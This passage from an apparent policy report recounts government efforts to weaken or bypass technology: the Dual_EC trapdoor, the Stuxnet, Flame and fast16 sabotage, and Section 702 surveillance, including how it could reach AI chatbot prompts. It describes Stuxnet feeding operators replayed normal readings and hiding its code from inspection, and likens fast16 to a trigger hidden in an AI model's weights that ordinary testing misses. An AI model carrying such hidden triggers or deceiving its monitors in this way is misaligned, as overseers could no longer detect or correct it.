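Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had already described the trapdoor in a January 2005 patent application, which covered both using it and avoiding it. They suggested that "trusted law enforcement agents" could hold the secret number. They also noted that secure web connections begin by exchanging unencrypted random values, which would give the holder the output needed to start using the trapdoor. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which could have asked for a secrecy order but recommended against one. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST approved the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013. Brown later said he had expected publicity about the problem to make the standards bodies withdraw the default points.

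In August 2007, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow publicly warned about the generator in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They showed that whoever had generated P and Q could predict the output, but said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately planting a back door. That November, Bruce Schneier advised readers of Wired not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, and kept the algorithm in the standard.

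### Bullrun, RSA and the withdrawal

Dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual_EC, although most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after that. Dual_EC was the default in BSAFE, a library that the American company RSA Security sold to other software makers.

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described Bullrun, the agency's programme for defeating encryption, and the related SIGINT Enabling Project, which spent about $250 million a year, partly to influence the design of commercial products. According to the Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. The agency had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse".

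NIST reopened the standard for comment and advised developers not to use the generator, and RSA told its customers to stop using it. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, responded in February 2014 that the company's encryption customers were increasingly federal agencies and their suppliers, and that making Dual_EC the default had let RSA meet certification requirements. NIST dropped the generator in April 2014, according to Checkoway and colleagues.

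### What is proved and what is inferred

No one disputes that d exists or that whoever generated the points could have kept it. Kelsey has said publicly that the NSA provided the algorithm, and Johnson's email is direct evidence that the agency suppressed a safer way of choosing Q.

The claim that the NSA kept d is an inference. Nobody has published the number, and none of the evidence described here shows the agency using it to decrypt a particular message. Cryptography Engineering noted that even the leaked memos referred to a 2006 NIST standard without naming it.

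In May 2014 Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, offered an innocent explanation: the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and did not mind if others used different points. This fits what the NSA told the standards committee in 2005. But it does not explain why the agency silenced Johnson, and an agency that expected no one else to use the generator had no obvious reason to pay RSA to make it the default. The evidence that the NSA created the trapdoor deliberately is strong, but the evidence on whether and how often it used the trapdoor is much weaker.

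It is also unclear what RSA knew. Keeping Dual_EC as its default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk was careless at best, but a payment does not prove that the company knew about a trapdoor. No known law compelled RSA to use Dual_EC. Certification rules and, if Reuters was right, money were enough to persuade it. Those rules also made American agencies likely users, so anyone who deliberately planted a trapdoor would have been gambling that no rival could ever obtain d.

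### Breaking real connections

To read web traffic, an attacker who knows d also needs to see enough of the generator's output. In TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, the server reveals some of that output at the start of a connection, when it sends random numbers unencrypted. It then uses the same generator to make secret keys.

Checkoway and colleagues tested this on four TLS libraries. They did not know the NSA's secret d, so they replaced P and Q with their own points, for which they knew d. They then recovered the keys and decrypted the connections on a cluster of 16 processors.

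| Library | Dual_EC on by default? | What the attacker has | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | Yes | One connection | 0.04 minutes |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | One connection | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | A series of connections | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | One connection | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, repaired | No | One connection and all the extra input | 0.02 minutes |
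| OpenSSL, repaired | No | One connection and all the extra input except the exact microsecond | 83 minutes |

The differences come mostly from how much output each library revealed. BSAFE for C exposed a complete 30-byte block, so an attacker had to guess only the 16 discarded bits. The Java version exposed 28 bytes, which left 32 bits to guess, or about four billion combinations. OpenSSL mixed in extra input, and each additional unknown bit of it doubled the work. OpenSSL's certified version also had a bug that stopped it from running with Dual_EC switched on, so probably nobody had ever used it that way. The researchers had to fix the bug before they could test their attack.

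Most of these attacks used between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar of electricity per connection. They also worked on recorded traffic, so an agency could store connections and decrypt them later. The number of vulnerable connections is harder to estimate. An early scan found the Java library's marker on only 386 of 8 million servers, but the C version, the easiest to attack, left no reliable marker.

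A proposed addition to TLS called Extended Random would have made the attacks up to about 65,000 times faster. It let each side of a connection send a longer random number unencrypted, so an attacker would no longer have to guess 16 bits that TLS normally withheld. Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed it in 2008 at the request of the Defense Department, which also paid for the work.

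The Defense Department's stated reason was that the public random numbers should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues could find no attack that this would prevent. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) offers two explanations: the NSA wrongly believed that the change improved security, or it wanted to make Dual_EC easier to exploit. Threatpost went further than the study, reporting the finding as new evidence of a second NSA tool for spying through BSAFE. The researchers found the code switched off in the Java library, and in 2014 they had no evidence that RSA had ever shipped a version with it switched on. TLS's standards body never adopted the proposal.

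### European ciphers with shortened keys

Some European standards had cruder weaknesses. The mobile-data cipher GEA-1, from the European standards body ETSI, had a 64-bit key but gave only 40 bits of protection, which ETSI attributed to export controls. In 2023 the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue reported that TEA1, a cipher for the TETRA radios used by emergency services and industry, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. ETSI rejected the term "backdoor" and again cited export controls. An attacker needed no secret number like d to exploit either cipher, only knowledge of the design and a modest computer.

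### The curve seeds: a suspicion that faded

After Dual_EC, people looked harder at other numbers from the NSA. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. Each uses a constant, b, derived by hashing a starting number called a seed. Hashing prevents a designer from choosing b directly, but a designer who knew of a secret class of weak curves could try seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA provided the seeds without explanation, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. These seeds are separate from Dual_EC's P and Q, and the trapdoor in Dual_EC did not depend on any weakness in the curves.

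Cook (2026) reports in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds in 2014. Solinas said he had made them by hashing a humorous English sentence, which he could no longer remember. Solinas died in 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the sentences. Valsorda doubted that the curves were rigged. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he argued that a weak curve would not be a "nobody but us" backdoor, because a seed is not a secret key and anyone who discovered the weakness could use it.

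*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the sentence theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random-number function started from the computer's clock, rather than from a sentence. For the most widely used curve, P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

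This result can be checked without trusting Anthropic or the NSA. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program, which reproduced the seeds for all five curves in the bounty. He also calculated that even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom, to manipulate the curves. The most detailed proposal for how the agency might have rigged them relied on 70 bits.

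The program passed over about half of the seeds that seem to have been usable, including the 876th for P-256, and nobody knows why. Valsorda's estimate allows for this, and he now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival. If the original standard had included the function and the clock readings, anyone could have made the same check in 2000. Nobody can check Dual_EC this way, because the NSA has never published how it generated Q.

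## Stuxnet and Flame: sabotage through trusted signatures and updates, 2005 to 2012

Stuxnet attacked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and Flame spied on computers across the Middle East. Most researchers attribute both to the United States and Israel. Both exploited software and signatures that customers already trusted, and no public evidence shows that the companies whose software and signatures were used knew. Their builders did not have to own a company, as American agencies owned Crypto AG, or supply a standard, as those agencies did with Dual_EC.

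### Reaching computers with no internet connection

Iran's plant at Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tall metal tubes that spin uranium gas about a thousand times a second. Small industrial computers called controllers, made by the German company Siemens, ran the equipment and had no internet connection. Engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows computers using Siemens's Step 7 software, and often moved files between machines on USB sticks.

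The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through Step 7 projects, the folders in which engineers keep a controller's program. Opening an infected project infected the computer. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates this version to November 2007 at the latest, and its control servers to 2005.

Versions from June 2009 onward spread far more aggressively. According to the American security company Symantec, they exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. From March 2010, viewing the contents of an infected USB stick was enough to infect a computer. Copies on the same network also updated each other, so one stick carrying a newer version could update all the copies at an isolated site. Each copy kept a log of the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with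 a presence in Iran. By late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran.

The attackers also stole certificates used to sign software. Stuxnet installed drivers, programs that run deep inside Windows, and newer versions of Windows could reject a driver without a valid signature. On 25 January 2010 the attackers signed one with a certificate belonging to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. A Belarusian antivirus firm, VirusBlokAda, reported the malware that June, and the issuer revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day the security firm ESET found another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron, another Taiwanese company. Nobody has established how the attackers got the certificates. Symantec speculated that someone had entered both companies' premises, which were close together.

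### Recognising the target and changing its speed

Stuxnet did nothing to most of the machines it infected. The 2009 and 2010 versions looked for one model of Siemens controller with a particular network card, connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to be made by Vacon in Finland or Fararo Paya in Tehran. Stuxnet then monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (turns per second).

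If everything matched, the infected controller raised the maximum speed to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, then returned it to normal. About 27 days later, it set the motors to slow to 2 hertz and return to 1,064 hertz, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle began again. A centrifuge vibrates dangerously at certain speeds as it accelerates or slows, so even slowing the machine can break it.

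*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compared these figures with those for Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. An official from a government that followed the programme had given the IR-1's nominal speed as 1,064 hertz, exactly the figure in the code. At 1,410 hertz the rotor wall would move at 443 metres a second, and its aluminium can withstand only 440 to 450. But the converters accelerated by only about a third of a hertz each second, so in 15 minutes they would have gone from 1,064 hertz to about 1,381. That might still have been enough to break a rotor through vibration.

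### What the operators saw

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, showed that the earlier version of Stuxnet replayed normal sensor readings. This version closed valves so that gas pressure would build up inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of readings and repeated them in a loop, so the control room and any automatic alarms received normal values while the pressure rose. Popular accounts often mistakenly attribute the replay to the later attack, which sped up the centrifuges.

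The later attack on rotor speeds had a simpler disguise. It suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read that memory would have kept showing the last normal speed, which looked right because a centrifuge is supposed to run at a constant speed. Langner thought that staff in the hall could have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

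An engineer who inspected the controller's program from an infected computer would not have seen the malicious code either. Stuxnet replaced the file that Step 7 used to communicate with the controller, and the replacement left the malicious parts out of the program it returned to Step 7.

### How many centrifuges it destroyed

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed there at the plant's peak. Albright and colleagues based the estimate on reports by international inspectors, which showed that Iran had replaced roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010.

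The inspectors' reports do not give a cause. IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway, and officials close to the inspectors put normal failures at up to 10% a year. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of converter that Stuxnet checked for. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. By October 2011, Albright's institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), was stating as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. But Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran. One reason was that it exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear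 program* (2013).

Iran plausibly replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, but how many of them Stuxnet destroyed is unknown. The stolen certificates probably contributed little to that loss. Albright and colleagues date the worst trouble to between November 2009 and late January 2010. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet had no signed drivers, and the Realtek signature dates from 25 January 2010, near the end of that period.

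### Flame's forged Microsoft certificate

Flame was built for espionage and recorded keystrokes, Skype calls, screen images and microphone audio. Researchers announced its discovery in May 2012, but it had been active since at least 2010. Its makers forged a signing certificate that Windows accepted as Microsoft's, rather than stealing one.

The forgery exploited MD5, a hash function from 1991 whose 128-bit output serves as a file's fingerprint. A certificate authority signs only the fingerprint, so a signature on one certificate is also valid on any other with the same fingerprint. In 2004 Chinese researchers produced the first MD5 collision, a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, but the files had to be identical except for a short stretch of random-looking data. In 2007 the Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens and colleagues removed that limit with the chosen-prefix collision,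 which let an attacker start with two quite different documents and calculate a block of filler for each that made the fingerprints match.

Flame's makers used this method in four steps:

1. They prepared two certificates, a harmless one of the kind Microsoft issued to customers for software licensing and another that could sign Windows programs.
2. They calculated filler for both until the MD5 fingerprints matched.
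3. They got Microsoft's automated licensing service to sign the harmless one.
4. They copied the signature onto the other.

The third step was hard because the attackers had to predict details the service would add. Alexander Sotirov, a security researcher, estimated that their request had to arrive within a one-millisecond window, according to Computerwoche's *Flame crypto attack was very hard to pull off, security researcher says*. If they missed it, they had to calculate a new collision. He put the total cost at $200,000 to $2 million, 10 to 100 times that of an earlier attack.

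With the certificate, an infected computer could pose as Windows Update to others on its local network. Windows computers can ask their network for a proxy, a machine that relays web traffic. Fillinger and Stevens explain in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that the infected computer answered this request and offered to relay traffic for Microsoft's update site. It forced the connection to drop its encryption, then delivered Flame as a security patch. The victim's computer checked the signature and found it valid. Installing updates promptly, as security experts advise, gave users no protection against this attack.

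### An unknown attack that others could have matched

Stevens had written software that could detect an MD5 collision from only one of the two files. When he ran it on Flame's certificate, he expected to find his own method, whose code he had published in June 2009, but he found a variant that nobody had described. In a statement from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, he said designing it had "required world-class cryptanalysis". Network Computing reported that the cryptographer Matt Blaze could think of no other case, outside espionage and war, of attackers using unpublished cryptanalysis in the field. Blaze took this as further evidence that a large state was behind Flame, though he found it odd that an agency would risk exposing such a technique in malware.

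In a closer reconstruction, Fillinger and Stevens estimated that each collision took about 40,000 hours on a single processor core. A cluster of 560 cores, which a university group could afford, could finish one in three days. Flame's variant probably needed about 27 times as much computation as the published method. The two researchers saw expertise in it but no sign of techniques better than those already public.

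The forgery was therefore a poor example of a "nobody but us" weakness. Stevens pointed out that any knowledgeable attacker could have used his published code to forge the same kind of certificate from June 2009. Microsoft and others had banned MD5 signatures for certificate authorities that January, but Microsoft overlooked its own licensing service. Attackers did not need a collision for Windows Vista and earlier versions, because any licensing certificate from the service could sign programs. Microsoft closed the hole in June 2012, more than two years after the attackers had used it.

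This suggests that Microsoft made a mistake and did not cooperate. If it had been helping, it could have signed the malware itself, and the attackers would not have needed to hit a one-millisecond window. There is also no public evidence that Siemens, Realtek or JMicron helped with Stuxnet. If the usual attribution of Flame is right, Microsoft's honesty did not protect its customers from the US government, which impersonated the company to reach them.

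### The evidence against the United States and Israel

The attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel rests mainly on journalism. In June 2012 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the two countries had developed it and that President Obama had ordered the attacks to continue. The code is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it. The valve attack checked for equipment labels that matched the numbering of centrifuge halls at Natanz. Albright and colleagues noted that Stuxnet's developers seemed to know details of the plant that international inspectors did not. Only a few governments had both the motive and the means to collect that information.

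Fillinger and Stevens considered the best evidence for who built Flame to be a Washington Post report, also based on unnamed officials, that it was a joint American and Israeli project. McDonald and colleagues found that the earliest Stuxnet was partly built on Flame's code, although differences elsewhere suggested separate teams of programmers. The shared code links the two operations but does not identify a country. The attribution of Flame is weaker than that of Stuxnet, which is strong despite relying largely on anonymous sources, and depends partly on it.

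### fast16 and falsified calculations

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described a still earlier sabotage program, compiled in 2005. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the program altered certain engineering software as Windows read it from disk, so that the software produced slightly wrong results while the copy on disk stayed intact.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published the following month, identified two of the programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. In both, fast16 interfered only when the simulation involved high explosives and a material denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and exceeds 30 only under the kind of shock that sets off a nuclear weapon.

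Above that threshold, fast16 understated the pressure in the material. One version reduced it linearly, from 100% of the true value at a density of 30 to 1% at 60, so at 33 the program would have reported about 90% of the true pressure. When Symantec tested this, the simulated metal compressed more than it should have, so a bomb design that would fail could have appeared to work.

The evidence on who made fast16 is thin. Its name appears in a leaked NSA file of instructions for the agency's hackers on how to react to other software they found on a target's computer. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA knew of the program and considered it friendly, though the program could have belonged to an ally. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, called it "probably US in origin" and said it was used against Iran, while Symantec did not say who made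 it.

Ordinary testing would have missed fast16. An engineer who checked an infected copy of LS-DYNA against a real car crash would have got correct answers every time, much as a tester could question an AI model at length without hitting a trigger hidden in its weights. The malware also copied itself across the local network so that an engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a second computer would get the same wrong answer. It did not spread from a computer if it found any of 18 security products there. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, almost ten years before SentinelOne's report, and only one of the service's scanners flagged it, with limited confidence.

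The targets may still have noticed that something was wrong. Fast16 contained instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added the instructions for one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users saw strange results, went back to the older version, and found that the attackers had targeted that version too.

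## PRISM and Section 702: compelled access to data held by American companies, 2007 to 2026

Flame's makers had to impersonate Microsoft to reach its customers, but the NSA could get the contents of a Microsoft email account more easily, by ordering the company to hand them over. The programme that collected data through this compelled access was called PRISM.

The law behind PRISM grew out of a secret programme that Congress had never authorised. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government needed an individual court order to intercept a person's communications inside the United States, which required probable cause that the person was a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush allowed interception without such orders, under the code name Stellar Wind. Journalists exposed part of the programme in December 2005. Officials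 then argued that the 1978 law was out of date because it required an order to intercept a foreigner's messages whenever an American company handled them. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (Goitein, 2026), a statement to the Senate by a lawyer who wants the law reformed, describes how Congress yielded to this argument. Congress passed a temporary measure, the Protect America Act, in August 2007 and replaced it with Section 702 in 2008.

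### From certification to delivery

An official booklet, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, sets out the process, which runs in this order:

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court which kinds of intelligence they want. The current certifications cover foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking.
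2. They also submit rules for choosing targets, for handling information about Americans, and for searching what the agencies collect.
3. The court, which sits in secret, checks all this against the Act and the Constitution. It can refuse, as it did with the first version of the drugs certification in February 2025.
4. Once the court approves, the two officials send directives to companies, ordering them to assist. A company can challenge a directive in the same court.
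5. The NSA chooses a target and "tasks" a selector, such as an email address or phone number that the target uses. Three trained analysts review each request, and the Justice Department checks the record afterwards.
6. The company hands over the communications.

The judges never see a list of targets. They approve the rules, and the agencies decide whom the rules fit.

### PRISM, upstream collection and "direct access"

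The public learned of PRISM on 6 June 2013, when the Washington Post and the Guardian reported on slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides listed nine companies that had joined, starting with Microsoft in September 2007 and ending with Apple in October 2012. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of these companies, and both newspapers initially reported that the NSA had direct access to the companies' systems.

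The companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers, and later official accounts support them. The government gives a company a selector, such as an email address, and the company must turn over the communications to or from it. Google said in 2013 that it usually sent the data by secure file transfer or delivered it by hand. The leaked slide that described collection "directly from the servers" probably meant only that PRISM got its data from companies, since the same slide contrasted it with collection from cables. In a separate operation outside Section 702, the NSA also took data from Google and Yahoo without asking, by tapping links between their data centres abroad, as the Washington Post reported in October 2013.

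Collection from cables is called upstream collection. Internet traffic entering and leaving the United States first passes through a filter meant to remove messages between people who are both in the country, though Goitein notes that it misses some. Equipment then scans the remaining traffic for selectors. Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a selector, a practice Congress banned outright in 2024.

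PRISM supplied most of the data. In 2011, the last year with a public total, PRISM and upstream collection together took in more than 250 million internet transactions. By 2021 upstream alone took in about 85 million a year, which a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), called a small percentage of the NSA's total under Section 702. If it was no more than a tenth, the total was at least 850 million. Goitein estimates close to a billion a year, based on the growth in the number of targets.

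### Who can be a target

A target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. The last condition is broad, because the Act's definition of foreign intelligence includes information related to the conduct of American foreign affairs. A trade official, an energy executive or a journalist who talks to ministers could qualify without being suspected of a crime.

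The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives these estimates for the last three years. The figure for 2013, the first year ODNI counted, comes from Goitein's testimony.

| Year | Estimated targets under Section 702 |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 |
| 2023 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 349,823 |

The number rose by 20% in 2025 and has almost quadrupled since 2013, rising every year except 2020. The estimates may overstate the number of targets, because the agencies count each selector as a separate target until they can link it to another. But a single target can be an organisation, and the count leaves out everyone who merely wrote to a target, although the agencies collect those messages too. Under the parts of the Act that require probable cause and an individual court order, the government had only 606 targets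 in 2025.

Most of the safeguards protect Americans. The law bars agencies from targeting them, or anyone inside the United States, and limits what agencies can do with their messages. Foreigners abroad generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The reform that privacy groups want most would require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for an American's communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that this would do nothing for users elsewhere.

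An executive order of October 2022 gives foreigners some protection. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, limits it to twelve objectives, and lets people in certain countries file complaints. But a president can revoke the order without Congress, and people who don't know that an agency is reading their email have little reason to complain.

Supporters of the programme can cite PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the board's staff, which puts the NSA's compliance with its targeting rules at 99.82% or higher between 2021 and 2024. That is good evidence that analysts follow the rules, but a foreign customer would object to how much the rules allow.

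### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo refused to comply with directives it received under the Protect America Act in late 2007, and in November the government asked the surveillance court to force it to comply. Yahoo argued that taking its users' messages without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. Its users knew nothing about the case. The government showed the judges some of its procedures without letting Yahoo's lawyers see them.

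The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and wanted to delay complying until the appeal was decided. The government then asked the court to fine the company at least $250,000 a day and to double the rate every week, for a total of more than $26 million after four weeks. Yahoo began handing over data in May. In August the appeals court for surveillance cases upheld the directives, holding that this kind of foreign intelligence collection did not need a warrant and that the government's safeguards made it reasonable.

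That court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that omitted Yahoo's name. The New York Times identified the company in June 2013, and the government released about 1,500 pages of the case file in September 2014.

The Yahoo case is further evidence against the claim of direct access, since an agency that could take data from Yahoo's servers itself would not have needed to threaten the company with fines. It also gives some idea of how long a company can resist, since Yahoo, which was rich and had a serious constitutional argument, did so for about six months.

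### The data-centre ruling and the 2024 definition

Another, unnamed company successfully challenged a directive on a narrower point. Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a directive. Until 2024, that term covered telephone and internet carriers, services such as email, remote computing services, and other communication services with access to people's messages. The surveillance court ruled in 2022 that the company did not fit any of these categories, and the appeals court agreed in 2023.

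Both published opinions hide what the company does. The New York Times identified it as a data centre for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center, the policy institute where Goitein works. According to sources in a news report carried by the NCJA, a criminal-justice association, the judges reasoned that a data centre doesn't itself let users send or receive messages.

In April 2024, Congress responded by adding a category that covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The law exempts homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodations such as hotels.

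The Justice Department called this a technical amendment. It promised Congress to use the new category only for the type of company in the 2022 ruling, and to report on that use every six months. PCLOB's staff wrote in April 2026 that the department said it was keeping its word.

Critics answer that the law contains no such limit. The Brennan Center argues that the government wrote the category broadly on purpose, so that nobody could tell from the text which industry it meant. ZwillGen, a law firm whose founder had represented Yahoo in 2008, read an earlier draft as covering business landlords, shared workspaces and hotels. The final version exempts hotels but not office landlords.

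If the reports about the ruling are right, data centres are the clearest case, because Congress changed the law to reach them. For everyone else, the critics have the better reading of the text, and the government's answer depends on a promise made by an administration that has since left office. A later administration could drop that promise without asking Congress.

### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and the 2024 renewal ran only until 20 April 2026. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Demand for Clean US Spy Law Renewal Splits Top Lawmakers* (2026) reported that President Trump had asked for an extension without changes. Members of both parties wanted to add the warrant requirement. In April the House passed a renewal that included an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had already rejected, according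 to NPR's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Congress kept the law in force through short extensions, the last for 45 days.

A deal to renew Section 702 for three years looked possible in early June. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies said they would not renew the law while he was the pick, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June. It was the first lapse since the law passed in 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

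Collection continued anyway, because rules Congress wrote in 2008 keep every order, authorisation and directive in force until its own expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had reportedly approved new certifications on 17 March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits, while any that refuse risk a fine of $250,000 a day, the same daily fine Yahoo faced.

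Yahoo's court defeat in 2008 makes it unlikely that another company could successfully refuse a directive. The court held that directives issued under the Protect America Act were still binding even though the act had expired. The Congressional Research Service describes that ruling, without naming Yahoo, to explain why directives outlast the law's expiration in 2026.

If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the government will generally need a court order for each target. It could not realistically get orders for 350,000 people, many of whom would not meet the probable cause standard. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

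In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay would put lives at risk. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

The timing of a renewal has split the Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections. Jim Himes, their senior member on the House intelligence committee, wants a renewal before the new Congress sits because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has fought the law for years, opposes any renewal without major reforms. A Republican senator, Mike Rounds, has described a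 plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and more than 25 civil-society groups have asked Congress to keep it out of that bill. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open.

### Prompts, replies and downloaded weights

Section 702 might have covered AI services even before the 2024 change. The older definition took two of its categories, electronic communication services and remote computing services, from the laws that govern police access to emails and other stored data. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies belong in at least one of these categories, and that prompts and replies are the contents of communications. Courts have accepted for more than 20 years that data passing between a browser and a website's server is an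 electronic communication, although no person is at the other end. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public, which describes a chatbot fairly well.

Pfefferkorn also cites a warrant that Department of Homeland Security investigators obtained for a ChatGPT user's data under the stored-data law, though she concedes that an agent may have copied the legal wording from a template. Her argument is about police warrants, and it applies to Section 702 only because the two laws share these definitions.

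An AI company that wanted to resist would start with the 2022 ruling. If a data centre falls outside the law because it doesn't let users send messages, the company could argue that a chatbot does too, because it is a party to the conversation and doesn't carry messages for others. That argument might work against the first category, but it does little against the second. The company could also insist on a separate ruling for each product. The national-security blog emptywheel (2023) interprets the 2022 ruling this way: the company that won offered at least two kinds of service, and the court excused it for only one. If so, Google's long history of handing over Gmail messages would not settle whether the law covers Gemini.

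If an AI company fell outside the older categories, the government could use the one added in 2024, since the company plainly has access to equipment that stores communications. The government would then have to explain how this was consistent with its promise to Congress. Or it could approach the data centre that houses the servers, although a firm that supplies only the building and power may have no way to read what is on them.

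Section 702 seems more likely than not to cover hosted AI services. But no public ruling has decided whether an AI developer is a provider under Section 702, whether a prompt that only a machine reads is a communication "to or from" a target, or how far the provider category added in 2024 extends beyond data centres. Existing directives remain valid despite the lapse, but it is less clear that the government could now serve a first directive on a company that had none in June. There is no public record of a directive to an AI company, which proves little because directives are secret.

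If an AI company had to comply, the process would probably resemble the one for email. The NSA would task the address a foreigner had used to open an account, and the company would turn over that person's prompts and the model's replies. End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading its users' messages, but an ordinary hosted model needs readable text to produce an answer. Deleting old chats would protect users only in part, because directives generally apply to data in transit as well as stored data.

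A Section 702 directive would give the government data. The government can also use a directive to require technical assistance with collecting communications, but there is no known case of it using one to change a model's answers or train hidden behaviour into a model.

If a user runs a downloaded model on their own machine, no company would hold prompts that a directive could compel it to hand over, whether the model is American or Chinese. But the law could reach a user's prompts if they rent a Chinese model from an American cloud service, or if they run a model on a laptop in Nairobi and connect it to a Gmail account.

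## Foreign distrust of American technology after the Snowden disclosures, 2013 to 2026

Under PRISM, American companies received orders that they could contest. Edward Snowden's documents also described two operations that bypassed the companies and gave foreign buyers more reason to avoid American network equipment and cloud services.

### Opened parcels and tapped cables

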